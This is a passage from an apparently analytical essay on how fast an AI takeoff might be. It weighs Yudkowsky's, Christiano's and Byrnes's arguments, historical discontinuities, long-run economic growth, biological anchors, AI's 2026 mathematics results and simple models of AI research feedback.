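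On this route, the years before the explosion look ordinary because people still do nearly all the work of improving AI. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving system either to get stuck without outside help or to improve explosively, with only a narrow range of systems in between. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds that the early stages could be hard to detect, because self-improvement may need few outside resources.

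The feedback could also begin in a system that is unimpressive in most other ways. The argument needs much less than Good's ultraintelligent machine, since natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Yudkowsky's median guess for the starting point is somewhere between an improved optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) and a fast, parallel version of the mathematician John von Neumann working on computer science. Such a system might be very good at programming but poor at persuading people.

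A pile just below the critical point, however, still multiplies neutrons. One neutron leads to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, counting itself. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. If AI research works similarly, AI would already double the effect of each human improvement when k is 0.5 and multiply it by ten when k is 0.9. The developers would surely notice this. The years before the explosion can look ordinary to them only if k rises very quickly from a low value to above 1, though outsiders might miss a slower rise.

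Christiano expects a slower rise, because AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it. In 2021 he suggested asking how long a given AI would take to reach superintelligence by itself, and guessed that the answer might halve each year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so an AI that needed two years would appear about 13 years before one that needed two hours. The slower AI would have reached superintelligence long before the faster one could exist. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that it would clearly come more than two years earlier, and neither had measurements that could settle the disagreement.

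A very strong feedback loop need not favour a single project. One system can leave all others behind only if self-improvement is the fastest route to greater ability. If AI systems gain more by buying improvements from each other, the whole industry accelerates together. Yudkowsky leans towards a single winner because he expects returns high enough to make a lead of a few days unbeatable. The final stage could be equally short whether one project wins or the whole industry accelerates.

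### A threshold of general ability

Even without feedback, AI's impact could change suddenly if many jobs depend on the same missing ability, as in the earlier example of 900 tasks. Astral Codex Ten describes a world with decades of useful toys and interesting specialist systems, until someone adds the missing ability. Developers might make their models a hundred times larger every few years and get modest results from every increase except one.

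In 2021 Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, had very few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations and is therefore almost worthless. He conceded that such cars would be valuable in a city built around them, but he did not expect anyone to build such a city.

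Steady progress can produce this effect. Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the job 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. A rise of about five percentage points in its reliability on each step takes the AI from useless to fairly dependable.

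The threshold route produces an abrupt overall effect only if a large share of valuable jobs become feasible at nearly the same time and partly finished work is worth little. By the same calculation, an AI with 95% reliability per step already completes a five-step job 77% of the time. As reliability improves, short jobs become feasible before long ones, so the economy as a whole may change gradually even though each job has a sharp threshold. People can also check the AI's work and correct its mistakes, so the AI may be useful before it can complete a job alone.

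For the final stage to be abrupt, a system with the general ability must also be able to apply it in new fields without much separate development for each. The years before the threshold would then look ordinary because researchers' progress would earn little money, however quickly it showed up in their own tests.

### A new algorithm that needs little computing power

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks the decisive system will not be a language model. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack and researchers have yet to discover. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a roughly uniform learning algorithm. Its design has to fit in a small genome, yet people with essentially the same design learn to farm, write software and run companies.

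He makes three striking estimates:

- Developers could train a human-level system from scratch with a thousandth of the computing power they were using for language models in 2022. One gaming graphics card might be enough.
- It would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from a system that is clearly relevant to human-level AI to superintelligence. He puts the corresponding figure in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast scenario, at millions.
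- The same step would take 0 to 2 calendar years, and might even happen within a single training run.

The estimate for computing power rests largely on his views about which computations the brain performs. He bases the other two estimates on a contrast with language models. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate human writing, but he thinks human knowledge then limits them. A brain-like system would instead learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Reaching human level would be the hard part, and going beyond it would take little extra work.

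This route gives the clearest reason to expect the years before the final stage to look ordinary. Until very late, the new systems would be worse than existing language models at almost everything, so few people would use them or pay attention to them. Training would be cheap, so developers would not need early revenue to fund it. Engineers would also gain more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. Byrnes does not rely on AI improving itself, because he thinks that by the time the system is excellent at AI research, it will be excellent at everything else too.

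One objection is that someone would already have found such an algorithm. Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare in technologies with enormous profit potential. But he points out that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a long-standing million-dollar prize. A large reward therefore doesn't guarantee that people find an idea quickly, although this prize was tiny compared with current spending on AI.

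A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that even a new algorithm would arrive in stages. Researchers would first find an inefficient version, perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and run it in a large data centre. That version could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone trained a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also make early versions more useful by combining them with language models or training them on human examples. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best human.

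Byrnes replies to arguments of this kind that a gradual takeoff needs some obstacle that lets the system become impressive but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one. The commenter suggests that the obstacle is algorithmic efficiency itself. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes answers that the long series of efficiency gains in language models comes from their reliance on data and computing power, and would not carry over to a brain-like system. His answer depends on details of an algorithm that nobody has found yet. The commenter's assumption is more cautious, since first versions of complicated software are usually inefficient.

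### What human evolution shows

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout, but only humans have built nuclear reactors and gone to the Moon. Astral Codex Ten notes that the number of neurons also roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, without any comparable consequences. Defenders of all three routes cite this history.

Yudkowsky thinks better wiring accounts for most of the difference, so he does not conclude that making any brain four times larger would have such effects. His conclusion is narrower and rests on the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If better wiring had reduced the energy needed for thinking, and extra thinking had brought little further benefit, natural selection would have favored a smaller brain. Instead the brain grew, which suggests that better wiring had made additional brain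 tissue more worthwhile. Yudkowsky singled out this argument as a new idea when he announced the 2013 paper.

The timing does not suggest that improvement was getting much harder either. About 3.2 million years separated *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separated *Homo erectus* from modern humans. Selection for intelligence may have become stronger over that time, which would explain the faster pace without any rise in returns. But Yudkowsky argues that returns cannot have fallen much, because evolution would have slowed drastically if each improvement had been worth much less than the last. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and takes about 875 generations to do so in a population of 500,000. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to 8,750 generations.

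Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so it could have missed a simple change that would have made them much better at technology. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales soar once it hires salespeople, but a company that cared about profit would have hired them at the start. AI developers do care about usefulness, so they should find such changes early.

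Yudkowsky answers that evolution was not selecting humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for things like chipping flint and outwitting one another, and the resulting abilities extended to physics. The human case is good evidence that general ability exists and that a modest change to a brain can produce it, but much weaker evidence that AI developers, who constantly test their systems on useful work, would overlook it until the last moment. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the comparison with chimpanzees deserves little weight.

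Christiano accepts that his reply is weaker for differences among humans, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability than it did chimpanzees. Von Neumann's brain was not visibly larger than average, but he achieved far more in science than most people. This suggests that large gains are possible without much more hardware, but not that developers would make them all at once.

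Another reply attributes most of humans' advantage over chimpanzees to culture. Humans are far more numerous, and language lets them accumulate knowledge over generations. A human raised alone would not invent writing or a nuclear reactor. If the advantage arose because our ancestors crossed a threshold for sharing knowledge, that change happened once, and better brains need not produce another like it.

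Yudkowsky takes this reply seriously, but doubts that humans are near the limit of what sharing can achieve. AI systems could copy a skill directly from one to another, while every human student has to learn algebra from the beginning. He also thinks chimpanzees would never understand algebra, however well they shared what they knew. Still, the first small amount of sharing might have brought most of the benefit. He admits that it is hard to confirm or rule out such one-time gains from growth records alone.

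The reply that accumulated culture set humans apart is especially relevant to language models, which learn a large part of humanity's written knowledge during training. If the reply is right, these models already have much of the benefit of that knowledge, and a further jump would have to come from something else, such as faster copying of new discoveries.

Human evolution could also mislead us because we can only observe a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that was extremely unlikely. Yudkowsky replies that if several very unlikely steps all happened in the time available, they should be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are too short to plausibly separate two such steps. An improbable step could still have happened earlier, before our ancestors were as intelligent as mice.

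### No date, duration or growth rate

According to Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records failed predictions, Good thought people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but this has little bearing on his argument, which is about what happens after such a machine exists.

Yudkowsky declined to name even a decade. He cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who calculated in 1988 that a computer performing about 100 trillion operations a second would match the human brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, several years earlier than Moravec expected, but human-level AI did not follow. Researchers could predict the growth of computing power but not how much of it human-level AI would require. Byrnes is similarly tentative when he guesses 5 to 25 years for his new kind of AI.

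The argument does not imply a particular duration either. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses "foom", the informal name for this kind of takeoff, to mean an explosion within days or hours. But in 2013 Yudkowsky allowed anything from seconds to years between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence. A two-year takeoff would fit his argument, as would some forecasts by self-described gradualists. Yudkowsky and these gradualists would still disagree about how much weaker AI changes the world beforehand.

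He also does not estimate k. He hoped that researchers would write down explicit curves relating investment to ability and reject those that conflict with history. *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), the announcement from MIRI, the research institute where he worked, presents this as the next step for every side of the debate. He thought that even a successful version would answer only a few broad questions, mostly with yes or no. Without such curves, the claim that "returns are high" fits too many different final stages to serve as a forecast.

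### Whether language models count against the argument

In 2013, Yudkowsky thought that better algorithms would matter more than computing power, and that predicting the arrival of AI from hardware trends was pointless. He allowed that someone with money might start an explosion by running existing algorithms on an unprecedented scale. Instead, companies spent ever more on language models for years, and the models became steadily more capable and useful without an explosion.

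Steady progress so far is only weak evidence against critical feedback, because human researchers and rising budgets drove most of it. A nuclear pile also behaves smoothly while people add bricks and k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, is still below 1. Both the abrupt and gradual views therefore predict steady improvement at this stage. How much AI now contributes to its own development is far more informative.

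The threshold argument has lost more support, because language models already have a mass market although they still cannot do many jobs. Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that a system trained on huge amounts of data can pick up many shallow patterns and be useful in many fields without the deeper generality that humans have, and that the threshold for that generality may still lie ahead. He could be right, but he has to give up the prediction that systems below the threshold will be nearly useless. His answer also makes it less likely that the world will still be ordinary when the threshold is reached, because the shallower systems can go on changing the economy while researchers look for the deeper ability.

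Byrnes says that scaling curves for language models are irrelevant to a different kind of algorithm, and points out that a 2020 study found different curves for two neural network designs. This is a fair reply, but he also expected language models themselves to remain productivity aids, in the same category as programming software, and never to become autonomous researchers. The 2026 surge in AI mathematics is hard to reconcile with that prediction, at least within mathematics.

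If language models become capable researchers, they may find the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes says he is not sure this would matter, because he is mainly concerned with what happens after the discovery. But it would matter for the length of the final stage, because language models would have begun that stage before the discovery, possibly years earlier, and his estimate of two years or less would cover only the end of it.

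## What historical analogues can and cannot show

Neither side had direct measurements of AI improving AI when they developed these arguments, so both turned to history. A forecaster usually picks a class of past cases that resemble AI, counts how often progress in them jumped, and uses that rate as a starting estimate for AI. If progress had jumped in 5 of 50 past technologies, the estimate would start at 10%, and the forecaster would then adjust it for any ways AI seems different.

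### Jumps in past technologies

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, is the most detailed count of discontinuities. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the firing rate of guns. For each point in a trend, the researchers extrapolated the earlier data, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and measured how many years earlier the point came than the extrapolation predicted.

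The researchers found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 39 of which exceeded a hundred years. Many of these came from short or noisy trends, where a departure from the fitted line means little. The researchers judged only 14 to be both larger than a hundred years and clearly outside the earlier trend. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) lists the ten events that produced these 14: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

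The same record gives very different rates, depending on what one divides by.

| Unit counted | How often large, clear jumps occurred |
|---|---|
| Trends | 32% had at least one |
| New data points in a trend | 1.4% were such jumps |
| Years | 0.1% a year for an average trend |
| Total progress in a trend | 14% came from such jumps |

The 14% figure seems more relevant to the final stage than the yearly rate, which would give a five-year stage about a 0.5% chance of containing a large jump in any given measure. The yearly rate averages over centuries in which little happened, whereas a great deal of progress would occur within the final stage. All four figures are loose upper bounds, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

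Nuclear weapons are the best-known case. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to roughly twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years under other reasonable trend lines.

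AI Impacts attributes the jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons to the amount of energy in atomic nuclei rather than to the chain reaction, which is Yudkowsky's picture of self-improvement. By weight, nuclei hold about a hundred thousand times as much energy as chemical bonds, as Grace notes in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), and there is a wide empty range between the two. On this explanation, a similar jump in AI would need a similar gap between one kind of method and the next. Byrnes's undiscovered brain-like algorithm would provide one if it exists, but a feedback loop among existing methods would not.

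The jump disappears if one measures explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, an additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace. TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and the equivalent amount of ammonium nitrate about $5,600. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. These numbers are rough, and the conventional ones cover only the explosive, but they show no clear improvement in value for money.

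Whether the first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, counts as a sudden jump depends on the measure. For a 140-character message, it was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend set by ships. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

The choice of trend line can matter just as much. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which made it about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had grown more like a hyperbola, a curve that speeds up until it reaches infinity at a fixed date. The ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. That curve reaches infinite ship size in the late 1860s, but nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

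Some patterns in the data favour Christiano's claim that whatever developers are trying to improve tends to improve steadily. The 16 trends in features that were not the main point of the product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The six trends that came closer to measuring a product's purpose are a small sample, but none had a jump equal to more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate.

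Other patterns favour the abrupt view. Aeroplanes gained speed and range for sixteen years before one crossed the Atlantic without stopping. None of that progress affected the record for the fastest crossing until their range reached about 1,600 miles, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Smooth progress below a threshold had produced a jump in crossing speed, the measure travellers would notice, equal to more than three centuries of progress at the previous rate. Grace adds that anyone following rocket speeds in the 1950s could have predicted a similar jump in how fast a weapon could reach another continent.

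Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in speed. Fifteen of the trends sharply changed speed, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year until the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace warns that this was a quick observation. If it holds for AI, a sudden jump would be a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old trend.

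Only two of the 38 trends concern AI. Chess programs never made as much as ten years' worth of progress in a single jump between 1984 and 2018. Neither did image recognition in 2012, when AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom, won the main contest.

### The history of economic growth

When researchers count jumps in technologies, they treat steady progress as the normal case, but the growth of the whole economy has itself sped up enormously. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes world output over the last 10,000 years as fitting a hyperbola.

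The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. For most of history, better technology in turn allowed more people to survive, which kept income near subsistence. Population p therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

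dp/dt = g × p²

where g is a constant. Under this equation each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. Kremer found that population growth did rise roughly in proportion to population until about the 1960s. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the larger regions, which had started with more people, generally had more advanced technology and denser populations.

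Robin Hanson fitted a different shape to similar data in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). In his account, growth is steady for a long time and then switches to a much faster steady rate. He estimated that output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and that industry was heading for a doubling time of 6.3 years. Each switch therefore made growth more than a hundred times faster. Another switch of the same size would bring the doubling time down to between nine and sixteen days. World output now takes roughly 25 years to double, and a hundredfold speed-up from that rate would still cut the doubling time to three months. Hanson thought the pattern only weakly suggested that a new mode might appear within a century.

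In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, working for Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the hyperbolic growth curve and fitted it to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. In the fitted model, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output, but he took the result as a sign that the system is unstable and that steady growth for centuries should not be the default assumption.

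Anyone who uses history to argue for a calm final stage has to account for these results, but the results imply different shapes for that stage. On Kremer's curve, a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling. That is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though the curve ends in infinity. A switch like Hanson's, from decades to weeks, could easily skip the four-year doubling. Hanson also combined elements of both pictures, arguing against Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff by a single project while expecting the whole economy to change speed abruptly.

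The evidence for continued acceleration is also weaker than the long curves suggest. Estimates of output in 5000 BC are partly guesswork, and growth has not sped up for about half a century, though both curves imply it should have. One likely reason is that richer parents have fewer children, so extra output no longer produces more people with ideas. AI could restore that connection if companies spend their revenue on chips that run more AI researchers. The curves alone cannot establish this, because it is a claim about how growth works.

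### Choosing the reference class

Statisticians call the set of cases used to calculate a rate the reference class. AI belongs to many reference classes. It is software, a technology with many uses, possibly a new mode of growth and, on some views, something closer to a new intelligent species. Each class gives a different rate, and the historical record doesn't determine which one to use.

A discussion among forecasters and AI researchers in 2021 shows how much depends on the choice. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, had reviewed 50 technologies and judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had probably involved a big discontinuity. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%. Like Christiano, he saw nothing in AI comparable to the new physics behind nuclear weapons. He also thought researchers had probably already made the easy discoveries, since the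 field was about sixty years old, and that a jump would have to come near human-level ability to matter for takeoff. These adjustments are sensible, but they reduce the estimate almost fivefold, so the result depends more on Shah's judgement about AI than on Sempere's count.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, objected to using historical analogues at all. He argued that the power of the first atomic bomb depended on physics, and that a physicist in 1940 would have learned nothing useful about it by studying the first steam engines and telescopes. The argument is convincing for someone who has the relevant theory. A physicist could calculate the energy in a kilogram of uranium, but nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for a general learning algorithm.

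People can also choose the cases, time windows and measures after they know the outcome. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant attributes part of the suddenness of nuclear weapons to the slow work of producing enough uranium and plutonium. Another replies that it is a mistake to pick the time window and the measure to fit a story. The development of nuclear weapons can look gradual if the window opens with the discovery of radioactivity, or abrupt if it opens in July 1945. Fixing the measure in advance, as Christiano did with world output, helps.

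A deeper objection is that people did the research behind all 38 of AI Impacts' trends, and their brains stayed the same throughout, as Yudkowsky emphasises. Technologies such as ships, bridges and explosives did not design their own successors. If AI takes over that research, the old rates will describe a process that has been replaced. The objection is weaker against the growth record, because in Kremer's loop, people have ideas that support more people, which increases the capacity for research. This loop led to a smooth acceleration, though over thousands of years.

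### Biological anchors

The sharpest dispute over analogues concerned the brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI by comparing it with biological quantities, or "anchors". The low anchor is the computation one human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for about a billion seconds). The high anchor is all the computation nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave weight to several anchors, most of them between these two, and combined them with forecasts of cheaper hardware, better algorithms and higher spending to reach a median date for transformative AI of around 2050.

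Yudkowsky responded in December 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. His main objection was that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about one from a figure for the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will use 20 watts. He also cited the failure of Moravec's 1988 calculation, as he had in 2013.

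This criticism is strong largely because the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, developers would cross that range in 17 years. At tenfold every three years, they would need 51. An error in either the anchor or the growth rate can therefore move the forecast date by decades. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied that he used Cotra's report to put rough bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it. For instance, it would be surprising if developers needed far more computation than the whole of evolution. A more general defence is that a poor base rate is better than none, because forecasters who discard the anchors fall back on impressions that nobody else can check. Cotra's readers could see which number was wrong and replace it.

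This defence works only if forecasters treat the poor base rate as a starting point and the precision of the calculation doesn't obscure how little the anchor has to do with AI. The anchors were also meant to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, so even a good one would not show how long the final stage lasts. At most, they supply one input to a takeoff model, the amount of computation that human-level AI requires.

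### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

AI's recent advance in mathematics is a much closer analogue. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives the speed of this advance as the main reason Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast in November 2026. He had expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

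On 20 November, a week after the essay, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the accompanying formal proof, written so that a computer can check it, is 17 million lines long.

The output was broad as well as deep. On 6 October OpenAI had published hundreds of results from an unreleased model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had put to the model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Patel concedes that AI has done best at tasks such as finding counterexamples, but only 21% of these results are counterexamples. Most prove or disprove a general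 statement in some other way.

Patel thinks mathematics and AI research both reward persistence and the ability to combine ideas from neighbouring areas. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers built largely from existing ideas and published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier.

The other similarity is that results are easy to check. A computer can verify a proof, and AI researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Cindy Wu, a critic of the essay, replies that most of the difficulty lies in choosing a measure that models cannot game. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and that real advances show up on many measures at once. The transformer's inventors wanted better translation, but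 their design also worked well for writing and generating images.

His argument about methods that work broadly has some merit. But his clearest example is prediction error, which is only a proxy for what a model can do, whereas a correct proof conclusively answers the question it addresses.

Cost is another difference. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for each of OpenAI's results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, all 4,000 attempts cost at most about $4 million, so it hardly mattered that nine in ten failed. Small AI experiments can be just as cheap. But if a company had to test each of 4,000 ideas in a $1 million training run, the tests would cost $4 billion. Choosing the right ideas to test therefore matters much more when computing power for experiments is limited.

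In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, written in August 2026, before the largest results, Toby Ord says he thinks AI has yet to show that it can choose well which mathematical questions to pursue. More mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would make no real progress by trying them in turn. Mathematicians somehow find the important questions without looking at most of the others. They also open whole new fields, such as probability theory, which the ancient Greeks could have invented but didn't. Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this, partly because nobody has a good test for it.

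Patel, however, argues that because AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without being able to ask deep questions, it may not need that ability to transform AI research either. Mathematicians want understanding, and a long list of settled conjectures provides only some of it. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) even sees deciding which mathematics should be done as a role that people can keep. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes their models better, so a machine that solves well-posed problems would be worth more to them than to mathematicians.

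This answers Ord's point about profound new fields better than his point about numbers. There are also far too many possible changes to a training method to test them all, and each test uses computing power. The best direct evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026). Models and human experts designed experiments for eight AI research tasks, and the same coding agent carried out the work for every model. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.4). But Sherburn chose the problems in advance, so the test covers experiment design but not the kind of choice Ord has in mind.

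The trend in these results depends on the measure, much as it did for the telegraph. The best models' skill, measured by computing power saved, doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. When skill is measured by the final scores, it doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

Automating proofs has also sped up individual mathematicians less than one might expect. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, reports being about 50% more productive, even though AI often does in minutes what used to take hours. Coming up with theorems, understanding them and reorganising the argument still take time. If the automated steps now took no time, a 50% gain would mean they had made up only a third of the work. OpenAI got far more out of its model by giving it thousands of problems that people had already formulated.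 An AI company could do the same with its own backlog of research ideas until it ran out of good ones.

Mathematics is still a single case, and Patel picked it after AI had succeeded there. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit his videos, and someone who took video editing as the analogue would predict slow progress. Mathematics is the better choice because Patel explains why progress there was fast, and AI research shares enough of the features in his explanation to make rapid automation of its well-defined parts likely.

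The analogy with mathematics can suggest how soon AI will take over much of AI research, but it contains no example of the feedback that would determine how long the final stage lasts. In AI research, a better training method can improve the system that looks for the next method. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not make the next AI system better at proving theorems, so the surge in mathematics came from improvements that AI companies made elsewhere.

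## How AI that improves AI is modelled

To predict how quickly AI will improve once it does AI research, forecasters need explicit models of the kind Yudkowsky asked for in 2013. Most recent models start from an equation the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant during the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

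### The standard equation

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, the equation is

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.

The exponent λ (lambda) represents crowding among researchers. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. In practice, researchers duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating, so λ is usually below 1. At 0.6, doubling their number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6 ≈ 1.5).

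The exponent β (beta) represents how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = L^λ ÷ A^β

If β were 0, a team of fixed size could improve A by the same percentage every year forever. If β is 0.25, each doubling of A makes the team's yearly percentage improvement 16% smaller.

While people do the research, L depends on how many of them companies hire. For A to grow at a steady rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so A grows λ/β times as fast as L. This ratio is the returns to software R&D:

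r = λ/β

If r is 2, each doubling of cumulative research effort buys two doublings of A.

Now suppose AI does all the research. When A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computing power, so L is proportional to A. Replacing L with A gives

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Each doubling of A now has two opposite effects. The larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being greater than 1. If they are equal, A grows exponentially, and if λ is smaller, A keeps rising but at a falling percentage rate. The condition r > 1 is one precise version of the premise that I. J. Good left out.

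Toby Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than for λ/β as here. Both equal 1 when λ = β but otherwise differ. For example, if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, λ/β is 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.05.

The step from a higher A to a larger L also assumes that more researchers can substitute for smarter ones, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers implausible for AI research.

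### How much the sign matters

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long repeated doublings take in three cases, where the first doubling takes one unit of time.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | Time for 30 doublings (about a billionfold) |
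|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.933 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 13.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| −0.1 | 1.072 | 13.9 | 41.8 | 97.5 |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 units of time, so A becomes infinite on a definite date. In the bottom row, each doubling takes longer than the last. The sign of λ − β therefore determines the long-run outcome, but it changes the time to the first thousandfold gain by less than a factor of two. If the first doubling takes a month, that gain takes seven and a half months in the top row and fourteen in the bottom row.

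Much of the debate about an intelligence explosion concerns whether r is above or below 1. The duration of the first doubling can matter just as much for the length of the final stage, since halving that duration halves every time in the table. The final stage could therefore be short even if r is slightly below 1, or last for years with r slightly above 1.

### Partial automation and growing compute

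The standard equation assumes that AI does all the research from the start. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy covers the period before AI does all the research, when its share of the work is growing and companies are also spending more and buying better chips.

Davidson first estimates the gap in effective compute between his start and end points, which are AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. His best guess is that training the more capable AI takes 10,000 times as much as training the less capable one, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. One reason is that OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold. On the other hand, people with larger brains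 score slightly higher on IQ tests on average, and a "heroic" extrapolation from this suggests a gap of only a hundredfold. He says such evidence can only weakly inform the estimate.

He estimates that if people did all the research, effective compute in the largest training run would grow about threefold a year, and a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks raises this to about twelve years. Adding partial automation by AI reduces it to about five.

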